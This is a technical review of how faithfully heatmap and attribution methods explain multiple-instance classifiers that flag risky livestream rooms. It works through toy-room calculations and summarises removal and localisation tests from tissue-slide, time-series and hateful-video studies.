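The sign of a patch's deletion score depends on whether the patch is more suspicious than the room's average, not on whether it is suspicious. For example, a patch with a logit of +0.5 makes a positive contribution to a room with a logit of 0.7, but deleting it would raise the room's score. A contribution heatmap would colour the patch red and a deletion heatmap would colour it blue, and both would be correct because they measure different things.

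Early, Evers and Ramchurn also average the patch-alone score and the leave-one-out value. In the toy room, this gives the greeting 0.01, because 0.27 and −0.25 nearly cancel out. The greeting would then look irrelevant, even though it has the largest effect on the score of any patch.

In a model like AC-MIL, the score also depends on where the deletion happens. If we delete a testimonial's patch vector just before pooling, the other vectors may still carry information from the testimonial, which would make its effect look too small. Deleting the underlying comments and rerunning the whole model avoids this problem but leaves replies to comments that are no longer there.

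### Sampling smaller rooms

Leaving out one patch tests its effect only when all the other patches in the room are present. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages the patch's effect over all contexts. If patches are added to an empty room one by one, each changes the room logit by some amount. A patch's Shapley value is the average of its change over all possible orders.

Three patches can enter in six orders. Suppose an empty room has a logit of 0. The pitch then adds 3 when it enters first (two orders), 0.4 when only the testimonial is already there, 1.14 when only the greeting is already there, and 0.575 when it enters last (two orders). Its average over the six orders is 1.45. The same calculation gives 0.94 for the testimonial and −1.69 for the greeting, and the three averages add up to 0.7.

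An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the patches. For K patches that means 2^K subsets, so researchers sample. KernelSHAP, a widely used method, runs the model on a selection of subsets and fits a simple formula to the results:

room logit ≈ φ_0 + Σ φ_j, summed over the patches in the subset.

The fitted φ_j approximate the Shapley values. Early, Evers and Ramchurn point out that KernelSHAP gives subsets of the same size the same weight and that its samples are mostly very large or very small. But deleting one sales pitch may change the verdict even when deleting 50 greetings changes nothing. Their alternative, MILLI, ranks the patches by their patch-alone scores, then uses the ranking to decide which patches to sample more often and which subsets the formula should fit most closely. In a live room, though, the ranking could be misleading if each part of a scam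 looked harmless alone.

### Tracing the score back through the model

Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations instead of repeated deletions. A gradient measures how fast the room logit changes when one number in a patch vector changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each patch.

Suppose the attention ratings in the toy room are 0 for the pitch, 0.41 for the testimonial and 0.92 for the greeting, and each rating is a linear function of the patch vector. These ratings produce attention weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Gradient times input then gives 0.60, 0.76 and −1.28. The testimonial now ranks above the pitch because strengthening it would also draw attention away from the greeting. The three values add up to only 0.08, so they cannot be shares of the room logit.

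A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can miss what would happen if the patch were absent. Hense and colleagues add that gradients in deep networks can be erratic. Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. For number d in the vector of patch j, the formula is

IG_jd = z_jd × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αZ)/∂z_jd dα,

where Z contains all the patch vectors and α = 0 is a baseline of zeros. The toy room gets 0.79, 0.71 and −0.80, which do add up to 0.7, the difference between the room's logit and the baseline's. The weak point is the baseline, since a room of all-zero vectors is not necessarily a quiet room, or any room that could exist.

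Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the room logit and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, one layer at a time. If q_ij measures how much unit i fed into unit j of the next layer, then unit i receives

r_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_m q_mj) × r_j.

The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small numerical corrections. The version by Hense and colleagues treats attention weights as constants in the backward pass. In the toy room, it returns exactly the contributions 0.6, 0.6 and −0.5.

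Relevance propagation has an advantage over attention for a model with several branches. AC-MIL's published heatmap covers one of four room summaries, while relevance propagation would trace the score back through all four. It would need additional rules for AC-MIL's recurrent networks and gates, because Hense and colleagues cover only attention, linear and normalisation layers. It also treats attention weights as constants, so if the streamer's pitch caused the model to attend to a testimonial, the pitch would receive no credit for that.

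### Eight methods, one room

The table gives all the results for the toy room, in logits unless marked otherwise. The last column shows the extra computation for a room with K patches. A backward pass, which computes gradients or relevance, takes roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

| Method | Pitch | Testimonial | Greeting | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | None |
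| Contribution | +0.60 | +0.60 | −0.50 | None, if the pooling rule provides it |
| Patch alone (score) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.27 | K runs |
| Leave-one-out | +0.58 | +0.56 | −1.70 | K runs |
| Shapley value | +1.45 | +0.94 | −1.69 | Up to 2^K runs, or one per sampled subset |
| Gradient × input | +0.60 | +0.76 | −1.28 | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | +0.79 | +0.71 | −0.80 | One run and one backward pass per step |
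| Relevance propagation | +0.60 | +0.60 | −0.50 | One backward pass |

With all the signed methods, the greeting lowers the risk score, but the size of the effect differs because the methods treat its attention differently. With fixed attention weights, the greeting subtracts 0.5. Deleting it removes that 0.5 and also shifts its half of the attention to the other two patches. Their combined contribution doubles from 1.2 to 2.4, so the score rises by 1.7 in total. The larger number is right for predicting what the model would do without the greeting, but neither is the greeting's true importance.

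The order of the two incriminating patches, the pitch and the testimonial, matters more to a moderator who has time to open only one. The pitch comes first under four methods, ties with the testimonial under two, and comes second under gradient times input. Attention also ranks the pitch below the testimonial, and ranks the greeting above both. If a platform shows a heatmap without naming the method, the moderator can't tell whether a bright patch would trigger the alarm alone or only raised an already high score enough to trigger it.

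Computation limits the choice of method, but less than in medicine, where slides often have more than 10,000 patches. An average Douyin room has at most 648, so leave-one-out needs at most 648 extra runs. If a platform flagged 12,677 of every 100,000 rooms, as in the example with one risky room per thousand, leave-one-out would need up to about 8.2 million runs for the flagged rooms. MILLI needs more computation, which grows with the square of the number of patches. Relevance propagation needs a single backward pass but a separate rule for each type of layer. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues note that integrated gradients need more computation but are easier to implement and do not depend on the architecture.

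For live rooms, leaving out whole users or whole timeslots would take less computation. An average room would need 36 runs for the users and 18 for the timeslots. The results would also be closer to moderators' decisions, since moderators suspend accounts rather than patches. However, none of these shortcuts helps when several accounts supply the same evidence.

### Evidence that patches share

Suppose a model uses maximum pooling, so the room logit equals the highest patch logit. The room contains two planted testimonials with logits of +3 each and a greeting with −1, so the room logit is 3. If we delete either testimonial, the other keeps the room logit at 3. Deleting the greeting doesn't change it either, so all three get a leave-one-out value of zero. The heatmap would be blank even though deleting both testimonials would lower the room logit to −1.

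Early, Evers and Ramchurn mention this weakness of leave-one-out, which is particularly serious for coordinated fraud. Scammers use several accounts because repetition is persuasive, but each additional account makes the others more replaceable, so each one appears to matter less.

Shapley values fix the blank heatmap here by dividing the total effect of 4 equally, so each testimonial gets 2. A different model flags a room only if it contains both a pitch and a testimonial. Its room logit is 3 with both and −1 otherwise. The table compares the two models, with the greeting treated as a fixed background for leave-one-out and Shapley values.

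| Local score for each of the two patches | Either patch is enough | Both patches are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Patch alone | 3 and 3 | −1 and −1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Shapley value | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

The Shapley heatmaps are identical, although the models follow opposite rules. Removing either account would end the alarm in the second room but not in the first. Patch-alone and leave-one-out scores differ between the models, but each is misleading for one of them, because patch-alone scores miss evidence that works only in combination and leave-one-out scores miss evidence that has a duplicate.

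The missing information belongs to the pair. If F(1,2) is the logit with both patches, F(1) and F(2) the logits with one, and F(0) the logit with neither, their interaction is

F(1,2) − F(1) − F(2) + F(0).

The interaction between the two patches is −4 when either patch is enough and +4 when both are necessary. A heatmap has one cell per patch, so it has no cell for the interaction. Any method that divides the total among the patches discards this information.

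This also affects how fairly a platform treats the people in a room. With ten interchangeable testimonials instead of two, each testimonial's Shapley value falls from 2 to 0.4, so a scammer could make every planted account look less suspicious by adding more of them. Where the pitch and the testimonial are both necessary, an honest customer's testimonial would get the same score as a planted one, because the score reflects the combination of testimonial and pitch, not what the customer did wrong.

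### Counterfactual attention

CAR-MIL, which Chraki and colleagues presented in September 2026, adds a second attention map during training. The ordinary "factual" map supports the model's prediction, while the "counterfactual" map shows how a small shift of attention would undermine it. Both maps use the same patch vectors and classifier, so any difference between their predictions comes from attention alone.

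If u and u′ are the factual and counterfactual attention ratings before they become shares, and F(u) and F(u′) are the resulting logits, training minimises

L = L_cls + α L_diff + λ L_div.

L_cls is the error of the ordinary verdict. L_diff is small when the factual map gives the correct class a much higher logit, relative to the other classes, than the counterfactual map does. L_div measures the distance between the two sets of ratings, for example as the average of |u_j − u′_j|. The constants α and λ balance the terms. Without L_div, the counterfactual map could change the verdict by rearranging all the ratings, which would explain little.

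For a linear classifier, Chraki and colleagues derive how strongly the room logit responds to a small change in one patch's rating:

∂F/∂u_j = a_j (s_j − F).

In the toy room this is 0.46 for the pitch, 0.39 for the testimonial and −0.85 for the greeting. Raising the greeting's rating is therefore the most efficient way to lower the risk score. Raising it by 1 changes the attention weights to 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73, and the room logit falls from 0.7 to −0.09, which reverses the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. The greeting is now even brighter on the map, but a moderator can read the map as evidence that the room is not risky.

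That is useful in a queue full of false alarms, because it shows the moderator reasons to reject an alarm as well as reasons to accept it. On a benchmark with planted evidence, the two maps together also separated supporting from opposing patches much better than ordinary attention did. The extra map takes little compute because it needs no repeated runs.

The method shapes attention during training, so it cannot explain a Douyin model that is already in use; the platform would have to train a new one. The two maps also still give each patch a separate number. If two testimonials are interchangeable, the counterfactual map may dim both without showing whether one would have been enough. The relationship between the maps also depends on how training measures the distance between ratings. On slides of breast tissue, the maps were strongly opposed when training used the absolute difference (a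 correlation of −0.67), but with a distance based on the angle between the ratings, the correlation averaged 0.20 and varied widely between slides.

### Rules over combinations of patches

Symb-xMIL, from June 2026, drops the requirement that every patch have its own score. It sorts the patches into a few meaningful groups, runs the model on every combination of groups, and looks for a logical rule that matches the pattern of results. For a rule q, let λ_q(S) be 1 if the combination S satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The rule's alignment with the model f is

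r(q) = correlation between λ_q(S) and f(S), over all combinations S.

In the toy room, each patch can be its own group, which makes eight combinations. An empty room scores 0, following the convention in the paper's simulations.

| Groups in the room | Risk score | "Pitch or testimonial" | "Pitch and testimonial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greeting | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Testimonial and greeting | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |
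| Pitch and greeting | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Testimonial | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| Pitch and testimonial | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Pitch | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

"Pitch or testimonial" has an alignment of 0.85, while "pitch and testimonial" has only 0.37, so the toy model reacts to either one and does not need them to occur together. If the alarm is supposed to indicate coordination, moderators need to know that the model does not check for it. No heatmap in the earlier comparison could have shown this.

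Groups also help with redundancy, because if all ten planted testimonials belong to one group, removing it removes them all and the risk score can fall. Luo and colleagues build on an earlier method that compared rules with interaction values like those in the formula for pairs. That method chose the wrong rule for two of three simulated tasks, while comparing rules directly with the model's predictions found the right rule for all three.

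The rules can expose errors that good overall accuracy hides. Luo and colleagues applied Symb-xMIL to a nearly perfect detector of breast cancer in lymph nodes. For a cluster of 25 tumour slides, the rule that ranked best most often was "normal or mixed tissue", which meant that the model was treating tissue without tumour cells as evidence of a tumour. When the researchers inserted normal patches from these slides into healthy slides, the model's prediction changed to "tumour" in 21 of 25 cases. A platform could run a similar test by inserting greetings or routine gifts from flagged rooms into normal rooms.

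A rule can have high alignment even when the effect is small, because correlation ignores scale. A rule could match perfectly while the risk score moved only between 0.50 and 0.52, so a moderator would also need to see the scores. The best rule may also be one of several reasonable descriptions. When Luo and colleagues removed all rules containing "not", the slides formed almost the same clusters, but the best rule for some of them changed from "not normal" to "mixed or tumour".

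The number of groups has to stay small, because five groups require 32 combinations, while treating each of 36 users as a group would require about 69 billion. A person or another model must therefore first sort the comments into groups such as testimonials and small talk, and sorting mistakes carry over into the rules. Grouping by meaning also puts comments from different accounts together. The rule "pitch and testimonial" might give a moderator a good reason to stop the stream, but it would not separate the planted accounts from honest customers who posted similar comments.

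## Removal tests: does the score fall when the highlighted parts are deleted?

If a heatmap is faithful, deleting its brightest patches should lower the risk score quickly, and deleting its darkest patches should barely lower it. Researchers can run this removal test without marked violations or moderators, so it needs little besides computing time. The best removal test results so far come from tissue slides.

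### Two curves and the gap between them

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues sort the patches of a slide by local score and divide them into 100 equal groups. They delete the groups one at a time, highest scores first, and run the model on the remaining patches after each deletion. Then they restore the slide and repeat the process, lowest scores first. Each pass produces a curve of the model's output against the share of patches deleted.

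If X_m is what remains after m of M steps and f is the model's output, the area under a curve is

A = (1/M) × [f(X_0) + f(X_1) + ... + f(X_M)].

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the difference between the two areas:

SRG = A(least important first) − A(most important first).

A higher SRG means a more faithful heatmap. The toy room illustrates the calculation. Patch-alone scoring ranks the sales pitch first, the planted testimonial second and the harmless greeting last.

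| Patches deleted | Risk score, most important first | Risk score, least important first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The empty room scores 0.50 because the researchers represent an empty item by zeros, which give the toy model a logit of 0.) The first and last rows cancel, so the result is

SRG = [(0.92 − 0.53) + (0.95 − 0.27)] / 3 ≈ 0.36.

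Attention ranks the three patches in the reverse order, so its SRG is −0.36. Gradient times input ranks the testimonial before the pitch and has an SRG of 0.33. Reversing an order always flips the sign of the SRG, so random orders have an average SRG of 0.

The test uses only the order of the local scores. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients rank the toy patches in the same order as patch-alone scoring, so they all get 0.36, although their heatmaps would look different. A moderator reacts to a patch's brightness as well as its rank. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that future work check whether the size of a local score matches the patch's actual influence.

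### Sixty settings with tissue slides

The largest removal study of these models covers ten datasets. In four of them the model sorts slides into classes, such as with or without a tumour. In two it predicts a quantity, such as the activity of a gene, and in four it predicts patients' survival. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested 60 settings by combining each dataset with two networks that turn patches into vectors and three types of model that pool the vectors: attention pooling, a Transformer, and Mamba (a newer kind of sequence model).

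For every test slide, the researchers ranked six kinds of heatmap and a random order from best to worst by SRG. Patch-alone scoring had the best mean rank, 1.8, followed by relevance propagation at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention, gradient times input and squared gradients had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. The paper's text does not give the mean rank of the random order, but the seven mean ranks must add up to 28, so it was between about 5.1 and 6.6. At least one of the three weaker methods therefore ranked close to the random order.

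Ranks can exaggerate small differences, so the researchers also measured how consistently one method beat another and by how much. The three leading methods beat the other three and the random order by wide margins, while the differences within each group were smaller. In many cases, attention heatmaps were no more faithful than a random order.

Risk classifiers are classification models, and attention did better in classification than in the other tasks. The researchers ran 1,260 pairwise comparisons. Leading methods differed significantly from weaker ones in all but two of the 60 settings. Both exceptions involved detecting tumours in lymph nodes, where attention tied with integrated gradients but not with patch-alone scoring or relevance propagation.

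Attention's good results on tumours may not carry over to live rooms. In both tasks a single small region can determine the label, but tumour detection is much easier. The tumour detectors separated the two classes almost perfectly, whereas AC-MIL still confuses many risky and normal rooms. Moderation also involves coordinated scams, which depend on combinations of patches.

Model type affected the ranking of the methods more than any other factor. Patch-alone scoring was best for attention pooling and Mamba, and relevance propagation was best for Transformers. Both Douyin models contain Transformers, so relevance propagation would be the first alternative to try.

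### Removal curves for CAR-MIL

CAR-MIL, the model with a factual and a counterfactual attention map, did well in a simpler removal test. Chraki and colleagues took correctly classified breast cancer slides and deleted patches from most to least important, ranking them by the difference between the two maps. The model's confidence fell smoothly, whereas a standard attention model's confidence did not fall steadily when patches were ranked by its own attention.

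A rise in such a curve means that the deleted patches had been lowering the score, as the greeting does in the toy room. A smooth fall is limited evidence of faithfulness, because deleting patches in a random order could also produce one by removing evidence at a constant rate. If a scam consisted of a dozen comments, a faithful order would make the score drop sharply after the first few deletions and then level off.

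The comparison also changes both the model and the ranking, so a steeper curve could come from a more sensitive model. CIA-MIL, which compares learned attention with random attention during training, produced a curve similar to CAR-MIL's. This suggests that a model doesn't need to learn a counterfactual map to get this result.

### When a bigger fall means a more confident model

Early removal tests on time series measured how far the model's output fell, using the area over the curve. For L deletion steps, *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, gives the formula as

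AOPC = (1/(L+1)) × Σ [f(X_0) − f(X_k)], for k from 1 to L.

Early and colleagues subtracted the result of deleting time points in random order, so a score of 0 meant a method did no better than random. They tested MILLET, their family of time-series models with the pooling rules described earlier, on artificial web traffic records of 1,008 time points each. Averaged over three network designs, MILLET scored 17.5. Class activation mapping, which reads local scores from the classifier's weights, scored 15.4, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, scored −0.7.

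SHAP probably failed because there were too many time points to sample well. Its 500 samples covered a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 1,008 time points, and it was still more than 800 times slower than MILLET. A live room with 648 patches would pose nearly the same problem. On 85 real datasets, the gap between MILLET and class activation mapping was smaller, at 6.00 against 5.71, and attention pooling did poorly.

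A result from October 2026 makes these figures, which looked like solid evidence for MILLET in 2024, hard to interpret. Rehman and Mondal (2026), in *SEA-Net*, trained the same MILLET model on the same web traffic data with two recipes, one of which took nearly four times as long. With the longer recipe, the removal score rose from 2.46 to 12.06, but a separate measure of how well the heatmap ranked the planted evidence fell from 0.681 to 0.643.

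Rehman and Mondal attribute the jump to logits having no fixed scale. A model that trains for longer becomes more confident, so each deletion lowers its logit further, even if the order of deletion is no better. In the toy room, patch-alone scoring has a removal score of 0.77 by this measure. If we multiply every logit by five, the removal score rises to 3.87, although the order of the patches and the verdict stay the same.

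A fixed training recipe doesn't entirely solve the problem. Among the models that Rehman and Mondal trained with the shorter recipe, a simple convolutional network had the highest removal score, 3.83, but the lowest accuracy and the worst ranking of the planted evidence. (They trained that network only once, so the figure could be partly luck.)

The objection affects comparisons between models. MILLET's lead over class activation mapping is such a comparison, because Early and colleagues applied the mapping to the original networks and not to MILLET. The objection matters little for the tissue study, which ranked the methods on the same model and the same slide. A platform that wanted to compare AC-MIL's heatmaps with those of CS-VAR would have to rescale the results, for example by dividing each heatmap's SRG by the highest SRG that any method achieved on that model.

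Using risk scores instead of logits would limit the scale, but since scores near 1 barely move, it would be safest to report both.

### What replaces a deleted patch

Most image models need a complete grid, so a researcher who deletes part of an image has to put something in its place. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared several replacements on a Transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the image unchanged but excludes the selected patch from the model's attention calculation.

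The table shows the area under the curve when the most important patches are deleted first, so lower numbers are better. The three named methods all use gradients.

| Order of deletion | Black patches | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

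When the deleted parts were replaced with black patches, every heatmap looked about as bad as a random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so the model was probably reacting to the patches themselves. With attention masking, the methods differed widely. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. This is a little too strong for the two best methods, which differ by well within the margins of error. But anyone who had tested HiResCAM only with black patches would have wrongly dismissed it.

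The study also helps explain why attention does badly in removal tests. Most gradient methods, unlike attention, produce class-specific maps. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient maps over the classes, much of their lead disappeared. Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the model's last-layer attention at 0.407. Attention still clearly beat the random order, which had an area of 0.512. On this evidence, an attention heatmap can find patches that matter to a classifier, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show which verdict they support.

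The result also depends on how much is deleted. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied over the whole curve, but rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of deletions. This early part is more relevant to a moderator who will open only a few patches.

### Do these models really accept any input size?

Deleted patches may not need to be replaced when a model learns from groups of patches, if Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues are right that such models can handle groups of any size. There is some support for this in their training procedure, since the models learned from samples of 2,048 patches per slide but worked well on whole slides, which often contain many more.

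However, a random sample keeps roughly the same mix of tissue as the slide, while deletion by local score removes one kind of tissue first. The groups also become smaller than any in training. A slide with 10,000 patches has fewer than 2,048 left after about 80% of the deletions, so the last fifth of its curve is less trustworthy. This problem can be severe, as in the digit experiment by Luo and colleagues, where accuracy collapsed on small groups.

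*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of very large images, warns that deletion may produce inputs unlike the training data, so it reports localisation accuracy alongside removal results. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls the same problem a critical flaw of methods that mask parts of a time series. One remedy is to fill the gap with plausible values, as *H-Sets* does by estimating removed pixels from their surroundings. Another is to retrain the model after each round of deletions, but that takes a lot of computation and tests a different model.

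Removal tests are harder to interpret for live rooms because actions in one patch can be responses to actions in another. If we delete the viewers' questions from the gambling room, the planted accounts give directions that nobody asked for. The risk score might rise because the directions now look scripted, or fall because nobody seems interested in betting. Either way, the change would reflect the broken conversation as well as the missing evidence. Tissue patches don't have this problem because the network turns each patch into a vector without using the others.

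Still, Douyin's logs already leave out less active viewers and parts of the streamer's speech, so the training data must have included many answers without their questions. Deleting a quiet viewer makes a room look as if the logs had left out that viewer. Deleting a very active viewer produces a less natural room, and deleting the streamer produces a kind of room that is absent from the training data.

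Before running the removal test, a platform could measure how much worse the model performs when rooms have fewer viewers. It would delete a random quarter, half and three-quarters of the viewers from every test room and check how well the model still separates risky rooms from normal ones. Qiao and colleagues did something similar when they retrained AC-MIL with the 30 most active viewers instead of 50, and the PR-AUC fell only from 0.731 to 0.716. But retraining lets a model adjust to smaller rooms, so this result doesn't show how well the original model would perform on them.

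### Evidence that outlasts the deletions

A removal curve can also stay flat because the evidence is spread throughout the input. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, gave a Transformer only 32 random patches from each lung cancer slide. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separates two types of cancer, fell only from 0.974 to 0.969. If almost any 32 patches are enough, deleting the top few hundred will hardly change the output, however good the heatmap is.

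Jung and colleagues also trained a small network to select patches that would be enough to produce the model's verdict. On the lung slides, its ranking scored 0.0274 on their deletion measure, better than the 0.0003 for an approximate ranking taken from the Transformer. But when the Transformer was given only the 32 patches that the network ranked highest, its AUC was 0.954, lower than with 32 random patches. The two tests gave conflicting results for the same ranking, so a single removal score is not enough to choose a heatmap.

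They also ran the test in reverse by starting with an empty slide and adding patches in order of importance. The model reached 90% confidence after a single patch on one slide and after 103 on another. The number of patches needed would be useful to a moderator, who can read them all if three are enough to trigger an alarm. If it takes 100, no short list of highlights can represent what the model used.

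When a live room contains duplicated evidence, the removal test penalizes small ranking errors heavily. Suppose a room has 200 patches with activity, including ten planted testimonials, and any one of the ten is enough to keep the risk score at 0.95. If a heatmap ranks all ten at the top, the score falls after ten deletions. If it ranks nine at the top and the tenth in the middle, the score doesn't fall until half the patches are deleted, and the SRG drops by about half. A moderator would hardly notice the difference between the two heatmaps.

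### A removal test for live rooms

Nobody has published a removal test on a live-room grid, so the tissue results are only indirect evidence about the Douyin heatmaps. They give good reason to doubt attention heatmaps, but they can't show that AC-MIL's heatmap is unfaithful. A platform could feasibly run the test on the roughly 1,000 risky rooms in the smaller Douyin test set, which has 10,967 rooms in total, and add 1,000 false alarms.

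A removal test should report results for correct alarms and false alarms separately. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) describes experiments on artificial data in which the heatmaps for one class often scored better on removal measures, while those for the other class better matched the known location of the evidence. If deleting the brightest patches ends a false alarm, the heatmap has marked its cause, and a moderator who opens those patches has a good chance of seeing that the activity is harmless.

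The platform would delete the actions from the log, not just the patch vectors, and rerun the whole model. It would keep the streamer's patches and rank only the viewers' patches, then test the streamer's patches separately by replacing them with samples from normal rooms. It could also run the viewers' test with replacements to check whether the result depends on conversations broken by the deletions. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) takes a similar approach to time series, using three replacement rules, with random and reversed orders as controls.

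The ranking has to leave out empty patches. Deleting them changes nothing, so a heatmap could get a high SRG by ranking them last, even if it ordered the active patches at random.

A related control would delete the busiest patches first. *CanopyFormer* (2026), a study of satellite images, shows why this control is needed. Its training method increased the overlap between the model's attention and forest 22-fold. The researchers then compared deleting patches in order of attention with deleting forest patches first, and concluded that attention did not rank patches by how much the prediction depended on them. AC-MIL's attention could likewise follow activity. If deleting the busiest patches lowered the risk score as fast as deleting by attention, a moderator could sort viewers by their number of actions and would not need the heatmap.

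The first deletions should be small. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* starts with small steps and makes them larger, because the relevant evidence can occupy less than 0.01% of an image and disappear in the first step of an ordinary removal test. If a room's 648 patches were deleted in 100 equal groups, each step would remove six or seven, and the planted comments in the handicraft scam could be gone after two steps. It would be better to delete the first twenty patches one at a time and the rest in larger groups.

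Besides the SRG, the platform could count how many deletions it takes to bring a room's score below the alarm threshold. This count is easier to understand than an area, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Testing 2,000 rooms with five heatmaps, two orders and 40 steps would take 800,000 runs of the model, about a tenth of the runs that leave-one-out heatmaps could require for the flagged rooms among every 100,000.

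A removal test could show whether CS-VAR's patch scores identify the patches that raise its risk score. Qiao and colleagues describe the patch scores as evidence for the session-level prediction, but the risk score doesn't depend on them. If deleting patches in order of their patch scores lowered the risk score faster than deleting them in order of the model's own attention weights, the patch scores would be the more faithful heatmap.

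## Tests against marked segments: does the heatmap point at the violation?

A removal test compares a heatmap with the model behind it, so it cannot show whether the brightest patches contain a violation. To check that, researchers need items in which the violation's location is known, either because they planted the evidence themselves or because they asked people to mark it. The Douyin rooms have only whole-room labels, so the evidence on localisation accuracy comes from artificial data, hateful videos and tissue slides.

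### How to score a heatmap against human marks

Suppose a room has ten active patches and moderators have marked three of them as part of a scam. The heatmap ranks the marked patches first, third and eighth.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure borrowed from search engines, gives more credit to marked patches near the top of the ranking. If there are n marked patches, only the first n places count. The usual formula is

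NDCG@n = [Σ m_i / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1)], for i from 1 to n,

where m_i is 1 if the patch in place i is marked and 0 otherwise. The patches in first and third place earn 1 and 0.5, and the one in eighth place earns nothing. A perfect ranking would earn 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so the NDCG is 1.5 / 2.13 ≈ 0.70.

Average precision, which approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, uses the whole ranking. At each marked patch, we compute the share of patches so far that are marked. Here the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8, and their average is 0.68. In a large item, the average precision of a random order is about the share of all patches that are marked, so 0.68 is excellent if 1% of the patches are marked but no better than chance if two-thirds are.

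For videos, people usually mark intervals of time. The temporal intersection over union (tIoU) is the time that a highlight and a marked interval share, divided by the total time the two cover. If a sales pitch runs from minute 10 to minute 12 and the heatmap highlights minutes 11 to 13, they share one minute out of three, and the tIoU is 0.33. Researchers choose a minimum tIoU for a hit. They then calculate precision P (the share of highlights that are hits), recall R (the share of marked intervals that the highlights hit) and their combination F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

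This measure penalizes coarse heatmaps. If a violation lies inside a single 100-second timeslot and the heatmap highlights only that timeslot, the tIoU is the violation's length divided by 100 seconds. The table shows this calculation for the video collections *HateMM* (2023), MultiHateClip and HateClipSeg. The segment lengths for HateMM and MultiHateClip come from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Temporal Label Noise in Multimodal Hateful Video Classification*, and those for HateClipSeg come from Wang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *HateClipSeg*.

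| Video collection | Average segment length | tIoU of a perfectly chosen 100-second timeslot |
|---|---|---|
| HateMM | 57.2 seconds | 0.57 |
| MultiHateClip (English part) | 24.5 seconds | 0.25 |
| HateClipSeg | 8.8 seconds | 0.09 |

A timeslot with a tIoU of 0.09 would count as a miss in any of the usual tests, but a moderator who opened it would reach the violation in under two minutes. Some video models use shorter segments. The clips in *CLARA* (2026) have median lengths of 2.0 to 2.4 seconds, so more than 40 would fit into one Douyin timeslot.

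### Planted evidence

Early and colleagues made their WebTraffic data by inserting one of nine patterns, such as a series of spikes or a sudden cutoff, into artificial traffic records. A tenth class has no inserted pattern. Averaged over three network designs, the NDCG was 0.612 for MILLET, 0.607 for class activation mapping and 0.266 for SHAP. MILLET led clearly in the removal test, but here it is barely ahead of class activation mapping. Even this small lead may come from Early and colleagues reporting only the result of whichever MILLET pooling rule performed best.

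On one of the three networks, MILLET did better on the removal test but slightly worse at finding the planted pattern, with an NDCG of 0.704 against 0.707, probably because it highlights fewer points. When the planted pattern is a cutoff, MILLET mainly highlights the start and end of the affected window. That may be enough for the model's prediction, but NDCG also gives credit for highlighting the middle. A moderator would lose little if a heatmap highlighted only the beginning and end of a sales pitch. A low NDCG can therefore mean that the heatmap covers only part of the violation, which is a much smaller problem than pointing to the wrong place. It would help to report how many patches a reviewer has to open before reaching the first marked one.

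The digit tests in the CAR-MIL paper also cover evidence against the verdict. Each bag contains images of handwritten digits, and the rule that determines the bag's label also determines which digits support or oppose it. In the "adjacent pairs" test, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 3 matters only if there is also a 2 or a 4. Similarly, a testimonial might be suspicious only next to a sales pitch. The "four bags" test has separate classes for bags with an 8, a 9, both or neither.

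Chraki and colleagues calculated the area under the precision-recall curve for supporting digits alone, then averaged the areas for supporting and opposing digits. Both scores are out of 100. Attention has no sign, so they treated low attention as a prediction of opposing evidence. CAR-MIL has a second map for opposing evidence.

| Local score | Adjacent pairs: supporting | Adjacent pairs: both kinds | Four bags: supporting | Four bags: both kinds |
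|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Attention in a Transformer | 81.5 | 61.7 | 81.6 | 51.9 |
| Patch scores with additive pooling | 66.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| CAR-MIL's two maps | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

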